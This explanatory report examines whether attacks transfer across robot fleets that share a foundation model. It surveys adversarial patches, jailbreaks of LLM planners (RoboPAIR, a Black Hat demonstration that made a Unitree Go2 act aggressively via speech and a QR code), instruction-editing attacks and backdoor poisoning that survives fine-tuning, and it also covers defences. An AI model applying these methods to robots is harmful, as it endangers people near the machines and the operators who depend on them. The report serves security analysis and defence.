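Adapting GR00T 2 takes little time. NVIDIA tested it on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts without any demonstration on that robot, and in 95 percent after five demonstrations per task. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, and further training took about 30 minutes on one gaming graphics card. These rates overstate the model's general performance, because NVIDIA had picked tasks on which it already exceeded 80 percent after five demonstrations. Still, a developer who can adapt a base model this quickly has less reason to train a new one.

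Inexpensive fine-tuning also makes robots less alike. If every warehouse can fine-tune the same base model overnight, they may end up with hundreds of slightly different models. If fine-tuning were more expensive, they would all use the maker's version. How much fine-tuning changes a model's weaknesses is an empirical question.

### Why makers keep their models apart

Companies that build both the robot and its software can keep more of the profit, and they control how the two work together. *Understanding Robots* cites Tesla as an example of how profitable this can be. If Tesla's and Figure's robots run only their makers' models, a flaw in GR00T won't affect them unless those models share an ancestor or training data with it. But integration also makes it easier for each company to put the same weights on all its robots.

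Physical differences between robots also limit sharing. Physical Intelligence's customers use its models to scoop dirt at a construction site, harvest strawberries and help feed cows. An autonomous wheel loader has very different controls from a pair of kitchen arms, and there is little public data for many of these jobs. A general model therefore often needs further training to be useful.

Developers still haven't settled on whether to run the model on the robot or in the cloud. A half-second network delay could cause an accident. Sunday Robotics moved its software from cloud servers onto its humanoid because home Wi-Fi was too unreliable. Developers who sell access to outside companies have a reason to keep the model in the cloud, because a customer with the weights on its own hardware might steal them. Most of the applications in Physical Intelligence's October announcement ran in the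 cloud, but the company also asks applicants whether they need a local copy. Moving the model onto the robots doesn't by itself make them less alike, because a maker can install the same copy on all of them.

Law and purchasing rules may also divide the market. NVIDIA's licence for Cosmos-Reason2 requires users to comply with export controls and sanctions, so some buyers may have to use another model. A public agency that refuses Chinese AI would face a harder decision about GR00T N1.7, an American product whose backbone is derived from Qwen, a Chinese model. An agency that checks only the supplier's name may reject one model derived from Qwen and buy another.

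### How many robots run a foundation model?

The clearest commercial use is small. Ultra said in February 2026 that it had a fleet of revenue-earning robots across the United States and was "scaling toward hundreds of deployments". One of its robots, running π0.6, packed orders for a full shift and worked without human help 96.4 percent of the time. Weave's robots folded laundry for paying businesses. Both companies have remote staff who step in when the model fails. Neither gave the exact size of its fleet, and their accounts, which praised the model, appeared on its developer's website.

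Other uses are closer to trials. NVIDIA says that Foxconn is using GR00T 2 to automate server manufacturing, Siemens is evaluating it, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence was not yet charging its partners for access, according to Leo Su, a newsletter writer cited by Understanding Robots. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that Google's announcement of the model gave success rates on tasks but no deployment numbers.

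Some robots that come with a foundation model are for research. NVIDIA has designed a reference humanoid on a Unitree body, with Stanford and ETH Zurich among its research partners. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* describes it as an attempt to standardise a bundle of hardware and software. If it succeeds, many laboratories will have very similar robots, but each will have only a few, so the robots won't form a fleet under one operator.

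Larger numbers in company announcements may not count robots that share a model. NVIDIA's March 2026 announcement has a heading about "the World's Largest Robotic Fleets" and says that FANUC, ABB Robotics, YASKAWA and KUKA have more than 2 million installed robots between them. The four makers are adding NVIDIA's simulation tools to their production-line planning software and its computing modules to their controllers. NVIDIA doesn't claim that the 2 million robots run GR00T or any other shared model. If Ultra had 1,000 robots, more than the hundreds it was aiming for, they would equal 0.05 percent of 2 million.

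NVIDIA's lists of Cosmos adopters include Amazon Robotics and Agility, but a company can adopt Cosmos to generate training data without running it on its robots. An attack on Cosmos at run time would not affect those robots, though a flaw in the generated data might still affect the models they run.

These sources don't support even a rough estimate of the percentage of the world's robots that share a foundation model. They suggest that fleets running a shared model were still small in 2026, perhaps hundreds of machines for one operator, and that most of their growth was still to come. The number of these robots could rise quickly, because a maker can add a model to robots it has already sold if their computers are powerful enough.

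Many of the robots people see most often don't need a foundation model. A robot vacuum can clean a floor with a map, a route planner and obstacle sensors, and many mowers and warehouse vehicles work similarly. Some also contain a small learned model that recognises objects, which an adversarial pattern might fool. But a jailbreak can't work on a vacuum without a language model, because there are no refusals to bypass. If thousands of these robots fail together, the cause is more likely a software bug, a shared password or a cloud service.

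## Does an attack found on one robot work on others?

A phrase or printed pattern that defeats one robot may not defeat another, even if both run models from the same base. An attack built on one model is said to transfer if it also works on another. To measure transfer, researchers build an attack on a model they have access to, called the surrogate, and then try it on other models. In published tests, adversarial patches usually work well on close relatives of the surrogate and lose much of their effect on models with a different design, though there are large exceptions. Nearly all of these tests took place in simulation.

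### Identical weights, different behaviour

An attack should carry over most easily between copies with the same weights, but those copies still receive different inputs, such as camera images and joint positions. If two warehouse robots see the same poster with an attack pattern on it from different aisles, the pattern takes up a different part of each robot's camera image.

ETH Robotics Club's *Experiment 3* suggests how much starting conditions can matter. The club computed a patch for one model and ran a simulated arm ten times with the same patch, three objects and instruction to pick up an orange, varying only the starting conditions. According to the simulator, the arm picked up a bottle in five of the ten runs. The patch was conspicuous, covering the bottom third of the image. The club warns that the simulator's labels are not human judgements of what the arm did. With only ten runs,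 the true rate could be from about 20 to 80 percent.

The wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every request, also matters. *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* reports that small changes in wording produced noticeably better results when Boston Dynamics connected its robot dog to Google's model. If a small rewording can improve a robot's work, it may also determine whether a jailbreak succeeds, so two operators who use the same cloud planner with different system prompts may be vulnerable to different phrases.

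Many models also choose their outputs partly at random. A language model usually draws each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Suppose the warehouse phrase works on 30 percent of tries, independently each time. One broadcast would make about 300 of the 1,000 robots comply, and after five broadcasts about 830 would have complied at least once. Randomness therefore protects a fleet mainly against an attacker who gets only a few tries.

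### What makes an attack universal

An attack is universal if one fixed input works across many scenes and tasks. A patch becomes universal because the attacker computes it on many images at once instead of fitting it to a single view. Lu and colleagues write this goal as a search for the pattern δ that maximises

E[J(x, δ, T)]

where x is a camera image, T is a random placement of the patch in that image, and J measures how much the patch disturbs the model. E is the average over all the images and placements. The placements include shifts, tilts and rotations, so the finished patch should not depend on one camera angle. But the attacker maximises an average, and a patch that is strong on average can still fail in a particular scene.

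How widely a patch works also depends on how much of each robot's image it fills. Lu and colleagues' standard patch filled 5 percent. In one series of tests, a patch of that size reduced the models' success rate from 97 percent to 61.5 percent. A 3 percent patch reduced it to about 80 percent, and a 10 percent patch to about 21 percent. A poster's share of the image shrinks with the square of the distance, so a pattern that fills 5 percent of a robot's view from one metre away fills little more than 1 percent from two metres. Most of the warehouse's robots would be too far from any one poster for these results to apply.

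A written instruction doesn't have this problem, because a scheduling service can send the same characters to every robot. Text on a sign is an intermediate case, because the camera has to capture it legibly, but the model can then read the same words from many angles. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) says self-driving cars and drones may be vulnerable to such signs.

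### Jailbreaks: a method or a phrase?

A method that can jailbreak many robots is less of a threat to a fleet than a single phrase that jailbreaks them all. The early evidence concerned methods. In 2024, RoboPAIR's developers tested it on three targets, assuming full knowledge of the self-driving model Dolphins, partial knowledge of the wheeled Jackal robot, which used GPT-4o as its planner, and no knowledge of the Go2's system, which used GPT-3.5. RoboPAIR needed only days to reach its 100 percent success rate, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*.

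RoboPAIR searches for wordings that work on its particular target, so these results don't show that one wording worked on all three systems. An attacker may need only one search for all 1,000 warehouse robots if they run the same model with the same system prompt, but ten if the fleet runs ten different models. At a few days per search, the extra searches would delay an attack but do little to prevent it.

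In 2025, Jones and colleagues extended text attacks from planners to VLA models. They could make fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA produce any movement in the models' repertoire. The text did not need to resemble a harmful request, because its aim was to produce a movement rather than overcome a refusal. A filter that looks for dangerous requests might therefore miss it. They computed the text from the target model's weights, which anyone can do with an open model.

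Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, a Russian-language press report, describes a more recent demonstration at Black Hat USA 2026, a security conference, where a team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 robot behave aggressively. The robot used a commercial planner, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER, in versions 1.6 and 2.0. BT6 influenced it only through its standard camera and microphone, without stealing a password or altering its firmware. Phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's context and could lead it to choose more aggressive behaviour. In another test, a QR code contained an instruction to find a person with a certain colour of shoes, run up and jump.

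This kind of attack matters for fleets because Google offers the same planner to many robot makers. A phrase that works on the planner in a Go2 might also work on it in Spot. What each robot did next would depend on which functions its developer had given the planner. BT6 found a skill called attack_people() in the Go2's firmware, along with a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A robot without those functions couldn't call them, even if the same phrase worked on its planner. Antipov doesn't give success rates or say whether the same words worked on both versions of the model.

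A jailbreak can also give an attacker access to the robot's ordinary software. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a Chaos Computer Club talk about Unitree's humanoids, reports that a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the robot's language-model agent and let the speakers run their own code with full privileges. Once an intruder controls the computer, the model's remaining refusals no longer matter, so the phrase needs to work only once on each robot.

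### Why a patch for one model can disturb another

An attacker fits a patch to one model's weights, so it is less obvious why the patch should affect a model with different weights. Lu and colleagues explain this through features, the numbers into which a model converts an image before it chooses a movement. They found a linear relation between two models' features (an R² of about 0.654), so a patch that shifts one model's features should also shift the other's.

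They turn this into an inequality. Let A be the linear map from the surrogate's features to the target's. Let Δz be the shift that the patch causes in the surrogate's features, and Δg the shift in the target's. Then

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) ‖Δz‖ − ε

The double bars mean the size of a shift. σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which the map can scale any shift, and ε is the most that the patch can change the part of the target's features that the map doesn't explain. So the patch moves the target's features by at least the size of the surrogate's shift times that smallest factor, minus ε.

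Suppose the patch shifts the surrogate's features by 10 units, the smallest factor is 0.5 and the allowance is 2. The target's features must shift by at least 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 units. If the smallest factor is 0.1, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing because the size of a shift is never negative. Lu and colleagues didn't measure the factor or the allowance, so nobody knows which case applies to real VLA models. They describe the overlap between the models as low-dimensional, which suggests that the map may shrink some shifts almost to zero. If so, the smallest factor is close to zero, and a patch transfers only if it pushes the features in a direction that both models share.

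Even a large shift in features may not change what the robot does, so the inequality is a reason to expect some transfer, but the experiments are better evidence of how much occurs. When Lu and colleagues removed the part of their method that targets features, the attacked models completed about 86 percent of their tasks, compared with 61.5 percent under the full attack, so most of the damage came from disturbing the features.

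Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific explanation in *VLA-Hijack*. A VLA model has to find its own arm in the camera image before it can plan a movement. Every such model learns to do this, even if the models represent movements differently. Fu and colleagues noticed that patches from earlier attacks had come to resemble robot arm joints, although the attackers had only tried to cause wrong movements. The team therefore designed a patch that looks like an arm and weakens the model's response to the real one. The model then plans from the wrong starting point, so every later movement is wrong.

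A simple test supports their idea, at least for one model. Fu and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of an arm into the image, without optimising it. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA's failure rate rose from 16 to 66 percent, while random noise raised it only to 27 percent. But the same picture raised the failure rate of CronusVLA, a model with a different design, only from 7.4 to 8.2 percent. The two explanations are compatible, since the appearance of a robot arm may be one of the features that models share.

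### From a base model to its descendants

Two robot makers may have fine-tuned the same open model for their fleets, and an attacker can download that model too. Lu and colleagues tested something close to this situation, using OpenVLA-7B as the surrogate and including among the targets several versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which starts from the same base but uses a newer fine-tuning recipe. They tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm performs household tasks. The tasks come in four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and each model attempted every task ten times.

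A version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned all four groups together succeeded in 98.25 percent of attempts without the patch and 5.75 percent with it. The same patch did less damage to four versions that had each learned a single group, lowering their average success from 97 to 43.5 percent. The newer recipe and the additional training had removed some but far from all of the inherited weakness in these four versions.

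Success rates under attack averaged 43.5 percent but varied widely among the four versions. The version trained on the Long tasks succeeded in only 3 percent of attempts, while the other three succeeded in 43 to 66 percent. The surrogate used to make this patch was also trained on the Long tasks, so it had more in common with that version than with the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because another patch, made with a surrogate without this training, also did the most damage on the Long tasks. Those tasks have more steps, and so more chances for something to go wrong.

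The other patch came from real-world recordings in BridgeData V2, so Lu and colleagues label its results "physical", but the robots under attack were simulated. This patch was weaker against the descendants of OpenVLA, leaving the jointly trained version with 40.25 percent success and the separately trained ones with 61.5 percent. An attacker who can't reproduce the target's surroundings may therefore have to accept a weaker patch. Even so, the jointly trained version failed more than half of its tasks, and a robot that fails that often is of little use to a warehouse.

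The patches had much less effect on π0, Physical Intelligence's earlier model, which differs from OpenVLA in its backbone, training data and way of generating movements. π0's success rate fell from 92 percent to 86 percent with the patch from simulation and to 83.5 percent with the patch from real recordings. The 2.5-point difference between the patches could be due to chance. Because success fell so little, an operator might not notice the attack.

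The result for π0 also shows that a list of components is not enough to judge whether an attack will transfer. OpenVLA and π0 both use SigLIP as a vision encoder, yet a patch that crippled OpenVLA's descendants had little effect on π0. OpenVLA also has a second vision encoder, and its training differed from π0's. A shared encoder may still make transfer more likely.

Ordinary mistakes in a shared component may carry over to the systems built on it more reliably than adversarial patches do. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, a program that looks for pairs of sentences that CLIP's text encoder represents almost identically although their meanings differ. It found 14 general patterns of error, such as ignoring the difference between "a few" and "many". The same sentences caused errors in image and video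 generators that relied on CLIP. If an encoder represents two sentences identically, a system that receives only the encoder's output cannot tell them apart. An adversarial patch depends on exactly how a model responds to certain pixels, which further training may change.

### One patch, twelve models

Fu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of closely and distantly related models. They computed one patch on a version of OpenVLA trained for the Spatial tasks, then tested it on that version and eleven other models. The others were OpenVLA's versions for the three other groups of tasks, and four versions each of UniVLA and CronusVLA. The three designs represent movement differently. OpenVLA outputs action codes from a fixed set, UniVLA uses a representation of actions learned partly from internet video, and CronusVLA uses several camera frames to predict continuous movements.

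The table gives each model's failure rate without the patch and then with it, over 500 simulated attempts.

| Model | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16.0% → 100% (surrogate) | 16.8% → 100% | 24.2% → 100% | 45.2% → 99.6% |
| UniVLA | 2.4% → 88.2% | 5.6% → 100% | 5.2% → 25.2% | 7.0% → 80.8% |
| CronusVLA | 7.4% → 28.2% | 7.6% → 12.4% | 4.2% → 25.8% | 13.8% → 17.8% |

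Fine-tuning OpenVLA on different tasks gave it almost no protection. This suggests that one adversarial patch could stop robots in two warehouses that had adapted the same base model to different jobs by the same recipe. CronusVLA kept working most of the time, and its four-point increase on the Long tasks could be due to chance.

UniVLA's results vary too much to be explained only by how closely the models are related. The patch made the version for Object tasks fail every time, but the version for Goal tasks only a quarter of the time. Some models also seem to be fragile in general. A patch that Fu and colleagues built on UniVLA's Goal version caused 63.8 percent failure on that version and 100 percent on the Object version, so an attack may work better against a fragile related model than against the model it was built on.

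Patches also transferred in the opposite direction. A patch that Fu and colleagues built on UniVLA's Object version made the four OpenVLA models fail in 90 to 100 percent of attempts, but CronusVLA's models failed in only 13 to 25 percent. CronusVLA resisted patches from both of the other designs, possibly because it uses several frames, but the experiment doesn't isolate that feature.

How far a patch transfers also depends on how the attacker makes it. The strongest older method that Fu and colleagues tested made the OpenVLA models fail in 92 to 100 percent of attempts, but UniVLA's models in only 10 to 25 percent. The new method raised UniVLA's average failure rate to about 74 percent, so a differently designed model's resistance to today's patches is weak evidence that it will resist later ones.

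### Small changes to the instruction

Attacks on instructions show a different pattern. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make a robot fail by slightly changing its instruction. The language model could misspell or replace words, or add a clause, changing at most 200 characters. It was trained only on attacks against π0.5 in simulation, then tested against six VLA models on tasks that were not in its training. In attacks meant to make tasks fail, it changed 13 characters on average.

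The altered instructions lowered every model's success rate. π0 succeeded in 91.7 percent of attempts with the original instructions and 65 percent with the altered ones. X-VLA fell from 86.7 to 66.7 percent, and GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of NVIDIA's humanoid model, fell from 98.3 to 83.3 percent. InternVLA-M1 and DeepThinkVLA lost 20 and 25 percentage points. π0.5, the model the attacker trained on, lost 16.7 points, less than four of the other five. With 60 attempts per model, the exact order could be chance, but there is no sign that the attack was weaker on models the attacker had not trained on.

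π0 lost 27 points here and at most 8.5 under Lu and colleagues' patches, but the two attacks are not equivalent. The patch was one fixed pattern, whereas SABER's language model writes new changes for each task. It therefore carries a skill from model to model and not a phrase. A single altered instruction might not work on a different task, let alone on every robot in the warehouse.

Much of the attacker's skill did not depend on training against a robot. Wu and colleagues gave the same editing tools to GPT-5 mini, a general language model without that training. It reduced π0.5's success rate by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker, but it changed more than twice as many characters on average across the three kinds of attack. This suggests that the six models share a general dependence on clear instructions more than a hidden flaw. Average success fell from 100 to 51 percent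 on the Goal tasks, but by only about 9 points on the Spatial and Object tasks.

An attacker who can change a robot's instruction could also replace it entirely, but staff are less likely to notice a small change. SABER is therefore more relevant to the risk of an unnoticed slowdown than to the risk of a sudden takeover. In a separate test where the attacker tried to make the robots take longer, the robots needed 55 percent more steps on average.

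A sign can slow a robot down in a similar way. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* (2026) describes research at Michigan Technological University on short texts that make a vision-language model reason at length before it decides what to do. Random paragraphs had almost no effect, so the researchers had to search for texts that worked. The largest slowdown, nearly sevenfold, was on Gemma 3, which Help Net Security describes as a best case for the attacker because it is closely related to the model used in the search.

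### From simulated arms to real fleets

LIBERO probably makes transfer look easier than it would be between real fleets, because all of the target models in these patch tests had learned to control the same kind of simulated arm in the same simulated scenes. Robots from different makers have different bodies and cameras, and if a patch works by imitating an arm, it may matter which arm it imitates. One of Fu and colleagues' results suggests that these differences are a smaller obstacle than they seem. They built a patch from BridgeData V2's recordings of real robots, and it caused an average failure rate of 64 percent across the twelve simulated models, about the same as the patch built from simulation.

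In most of these attacks, any failed task counts as a success for the attacker, so they are better evidence about stopping a fleet than about controlling what it does. SABER's results show that these goals differ. When its attacker tried to cause more collisions, excessive force and other violations, total violations rose by 33 percent on average. But on the Spatial tasks, π0 and InternVLA-M1 committed fewer violations under attack than without it, possibly because a disturbed robot does less.

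The models under attack are also mostly research models with open weights. Gemini Robotics-ER, the planner attacked in the Black Hat demonstration, is an exception. The patch and instruction tests did not include the versions of π0.6 that packed orders and folded laundry for paying customers. An attacker using a patch against such a fleet has to guess which open model is most similar to the one the robots run. The guess is easy if the robots run a fine-tuned version of an open model. The attacker has much less information if the maker trained its own model and kept the weights private, unless that maker bought the same backbone as other makers.

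Physical tests of transfer are rare. Lu and colleagues tried their patch on one real robot arm, which failed every repeated run of three tasks. They did not name the model that controlled the arm, so readers can't tell how closely it was related to the model used to develop the patch. They expect physical transfer to be harder in general, because real scenes are more cluttered and the software that smooths a robot's movements can absorb some errors. RoboPAIR's developers attacked two different physical robots, but the program searched for jailbreaks on each. None of these studies showed that one jailbreak or patch worked on several different physical robots. They also don't report how often one phrase works across many physical copies of the same robot, which is the case that matters most for a fleet with a single model.

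Attacks on ordinary software flaws have worked on more than one robot, though only in a small test. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found two ways to take full control of the computer that runs a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid's motors and camera, and that he reproduced the flaws on four robots. The flaws were in the robot's conventional code, not in a learned model. Exploiting them doesn't depend on the camera angle or on how a model interprets a sentence, so the attack is more likely to work the same way on every robot with the affected software.

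## Can one poisoned model plant the same trigger in many robots?

An attacker who uses a jailbreak or an adversarial patch has to find a weakness the model already has, then hope it carries over to other robots. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness before the robots go into service. If the maker of the warehouse robots unknowingly installs a backdoored model on all 1,000, every robot has the same hidden response to the same trigger, and neither the maker nor the warehouse operator has a reason to suspect anything until the trigger appears.

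Each robot still has to encounter the trigger. An attacker could choose an object that robots see often, such as a mug, but then the maker's testers would probably see the robot misbehave. A rare trigger is harder to discover by accident, but someone has to put it in front of the robots.

### How an attacker can get into a model

Robot developers often train on recordings that other people made, and an attacker can add poisoned ones without access to the model. If one customer fine-tunes on the poisoned recordings, the backdoor starts in that customer's fleet. If they go into a popular public dataset, several developers may train on them.

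An attacker can also poison a base model before anyone downloads it. This requires control of the model's files, which a dishonest publisher or an intruder would have. Developers share LoRA weights too, which are small files that adjust a base model for a particular job. *ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes compromised LoRA files among the risks.

A fine-tuning service has even more control over a customer's finished model. The customer sends its recordings and gets back a model, or access to one, without seeing how the service trained it. A dishonest employee at a service with many customers could plant the same trigger in all their models. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *TrustVLA* that end users can't audit how a VLA model reaches them.

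### Planting a trigger

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, assume that the attacker controls the training, as a dishonest fine-tuning service would. The attacker first retrains only the part of the model that turns camera images into features, and looks for weights that minimise the average of

‖f(x) − f_ref(x)‖² − α‖f(x + trigger) − f(x)‖²

Here x is an ordinary input, f(x) is the altered model's features for it, and f_ref(x) is the original model's features. The first term keeps the features of ordinary images close to what they were. The second has a minus sign, so training pushes the features of an image with the trigger away from those of the same image without it. α sets the balance between the two terms. The similarity between the features of images with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

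The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean data. The rest learns to act on ordinary features but is never trained on the ones the trigger produces. When the trigger comes into view, the simulated arm starts its task normally, then drifts off course and fails.

GoBA, the attack in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), required access only to the training data. People used a controller to record simulated demonstrations in which the arm, instead of following its instruction, picked up a box with a toxic-material label and put it on the right side of the work surface. These recordings made up 10 percent of the data, or about 56 for every 500 clean ones.

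With the box in the scene, OpenVLA and π0 both failed their instructed tasks almost every time, but π0 reached the attacker's goal in 97 percent of attempts and OpenVLA in 58 percent. In most of its other attempts, OpenVLA touched the box but couldn't complete the goal. When the object was a knife, which is hard to grasp, OpenVLA's success rate at the attacker's goal fell to 26 percent. A backdoor can therefore stop a robot from doing its task fairly reliably, but it is less reliable at making the robot do something it is bad at.

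In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a slight change in the arm's joint positions at the start of a task as the trigger, which would not look unusual on any camera. They poisoned 10 percent of the training data, or ten recordings per task. In the poisoned recordings, the arm starts from the altered pose and makes the reverse of each correct movement. They tested five models on a real, inexpensive SO-101 arm, with 100 trials per task. To set off the backdoor, someone has to set the arm's starting pose, and Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician doing so.

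The table compares the three attacks. Ordinary success means success without the trigger, first for a clean model and then for the backdoored one.

| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker needs | Ordinary success | Result with the trigger | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Block of pixels, red mug or red stick | Control of training | OpenVLA: 95–98% → 93–100% | Robot completes 0–5% of tasks | Simulated |
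| GoBA | Box with a toxic-material label | 10% of demonstrations | π0: 85–99% → 87–99%; OpenVLA: 54–88% → 59–93% | Robot reaches the attacker's goal in 97% (π0) or 58% (OpenVLA) of attempts | Simulated |
| *State Backdoor* | Arm's starting pose | 10% of recordings, and access to the arm | Five models: 80–100% → 79–97% | Robot fails 90–98% of tasks | Real |

Visible triggers were less reliable on the real arm. Guo and colleagues also tried BadVLA there, and the robot failed in only 54 to 76 percent of trials with the trigger, including some it would have failed without it. An object's appearance changes with angle and lighting, and *BEAT*, a paper on backdoors in robots that plan with a vision-language model, identifies this variation as an obstacle for attackers. In a fleet, it would make some robots miss a trigger that others respond to.

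### How much data does an attacker have to poison?

Crude poisoning often fails. In a BadVLA experiment that paired a trigger with random movements in the training data, the model could no longer do its tasks even without the trigger, which any tester would notice. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a conflict during training. Two nearly identical images, one with the trigger and one without, call for very different movements, so they push the model's weights in opposing directions. The clean examples usually have the greater effect because there are more of them. When Chen and colleagues limited BadVLA to poisoning data, it reached only 13 percent success on LIBERO's Spatial tasks.

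Their own method adds a faint pattern to the poisoned images so that the two lessons conflict less. With 5 percent of the data poisoned this way, OpenVLA performed the attacker's chosen action more than 80 percent of the time in simulation.

GoBA worked without any such pattern, probably because a person had carried out the wrong task competently in its demonstrations, so the model could learn it like any other task. Guo and colleagues found something similar with a small VLA model. It failed in 68 to 76 percent of triggered trials when the poisoned recordings contained random movements, and in about 90 percent when they contained reversed movements, which follow a consistent rule.

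An attacker could easily slip ten poisoned recordings into a customer's fine-tuning data, but poisoning the same share of a base model's data would take much more work. GR00T 2 was trained on 23,500 hours of robot recordings, so an attacker would have to add about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time recording, to make up 10 percent of the total. These experiments used small datasets, so they don't show whether an attacker would need the same share of such a large one.

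### Does fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

Suppose 50 companies download the same backdoored base model, and each fine-tunes it for 1,000 robots. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning in every company's version, all 50,000 robots will respond to the same trigger, even though the companies' models have different weights.

*BadVLA* planted a backdoor in a model for one group of LIBERO tasks and reports that the backdoor survived fine-tuning on clean data for each of the other groups. Attack success on the new tasks ranged from 71 to 100 percent and averaged 93 percent.

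Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found the opposite when they ran the attack as a comparison for their own. After clean fine-tuning, BadVLA's success rate on OpenVLA averaged 32 percent. They argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker having some influence over the customer's fine-tuning. BadVLA puts the backdoor in the part of the model that processes images, then freezes that part in the second stage of training. If the later fine-tuning also left it frozen, the backdoor would survive almost by definition. A customer who froze the same part to save computing would also preserve the backdoor.

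Zhou, Wei and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned clean models for several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The vision and language components changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's joint positions. Their attack, INFUSE, trains the backdoor only into the parts that barely change. They mainly used a blue mug as the trigger. The attacker needs full control of the base model before its release, but no access to the customer's data or training.

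They measured attack success with a formula that BadVLA also uses:

(1 − B_trigger / N_trigger) × (B_clean / N_clean)

B is the backdoored model's success rate at its ordinary tasks and N is a normal model's, with or without the trigger in view. The score is high only if the backdoored model fails when the trigger is in view and otherwise works about as well as a normal model. The table shows the average scores after the customer's clean fine-tuning.

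| Model after fine-tuning | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulated | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The backdoor's location accounted for most of the difference. The score after fine-tuning was 42 percent when the team trained the backdoor into the whole of OpenVLA, but 11 percent when they put the same backdoor only in the parts that change most.

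The 79.8 percent figure makes the effect on the real arm look larger than it was, because the robot already failed most of the time without the mug. A normal model succeeded 29 percent of the time on the three real tasks, and the backdoored model succeeded 28 percent of the time without the mug and about 5 percent with it. The effect was much clearer in simulation, where the robots were competent. On the Object tasks, the backdoored OpenVLA succeeded in 98 percent of attempts without the mug and in none with it.

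Guo and colleagues found that their trigger remained easy to detect after light fine-tuning but faded as fine-tuning continued. They had proposed using it as a watermark, so that the owner of a dataset could check whether someone had trained a model on it.

These results suggest that fine-tuning weakens a backdoor unless its designer has planned for fine-tuning, as a capable attacker would. But the evidence for lasting backdoors comes mainly from one team, which chose where to hide its backdoor by studying fine-tuning on the same groups of tasks it later used for testing. A customer with a very different robot, or much more data, might change the model more than those tests did.

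The experiments on these four attacks also started from finished VLA models. If robot makers share only a backbone, such as PaliGemma or Qwen, their models have less in common, because turning a backbone into a VLA model takes far more training than adapting a finished one. None of the experiments tested whether a backdoor in a backbone would survive that training.

### Why acceptance tests miss a dormant trigger

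A backdoored robot can pass a buyer's normal tests, which check whether it can do its job. With GoBA, OpenVLA did slightly better at its ordinary tasks than the clean model. With INFUSE, it did slightly worse, averaging 95.0 percent success compared with 96.4. To detect a gap that small reliably, a buyer would need a clean version for comparison and more than 3,000 trials of each model. Even then, the gap might only reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

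The test would have to include the trigger, and the buyer doesn't know what it is. A rare trigger, like a rare jailbreak phrase, is unlikely to turn up by chance. Even a tester who happened to use the right kind of object could easily choose the wrong size and see nothing unusual. In one set of GoBA experiments, the trigger was a packet of cookies. A packet with a tenth of the normal width, height and depth worked about as well as a full-sized one, but, with one exception, each model responded only to the size it had seen in training.

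A supervisor who sees the backdoor in action may not recognise it either. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, compares three attacks on the same simulated task. Under BadVLA, the arm moved away from the objects. Under DropVLA, it approached an object but opened its gripper at the wrong moment. Under GoBA, it picked up the toxic box and carried it smoothly, so it appeared to be doing a different task well.

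### Finding and removing a backdoor

The simplest defence, degrading the camera image in the hope of destroying the trigger, has little effect on these attacks. INFUSE's score stayed above 87 percent under heavy image compression or added noise, and BadVLA's stayed above 94 percent, because the models respond to objects and general features more than to exact pixels.

Newer methods look for the trigger while the robot is running. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, February 2026) presents one called Bera. A VLA model divides an image into small pieces, called tokens, and gives some more weight than others. A backdoored model gives abnormal weight to the trigger. Bera finds the suspicious tokens, masks that part of the image and reconstructs the scene without the trigger, so the robot can continue its task. Li and colleagues report that attacks succeeded much less often on several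 kinds of robot, with ordinary performance intact.

*TrustVLA* (July 2026) describes a related method that monitors the model's uncertainty. In the poisoned models it examined, masking one small area of the image returned the uncertainty to normal, which revealed where the trigger was. The paper tested the method on OpenVLA and π0.5. Neither method requires retraining, so an operator could protect a fleet without knowing who planted the backdoor or how.

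Both methods search the image, so they probably wouldn't find a trigger in the arm's starting pose. Guo and colleagues tested three older defences against their attack, and all three failed. One, which keeps a model's attention on meaningful parts of the image, lowered attack success only from 90.0 to 89.7 percent. Ordinary software that returns every arm to an approved pose before each task might work better, provided the attacker can't alter the pose or the software.

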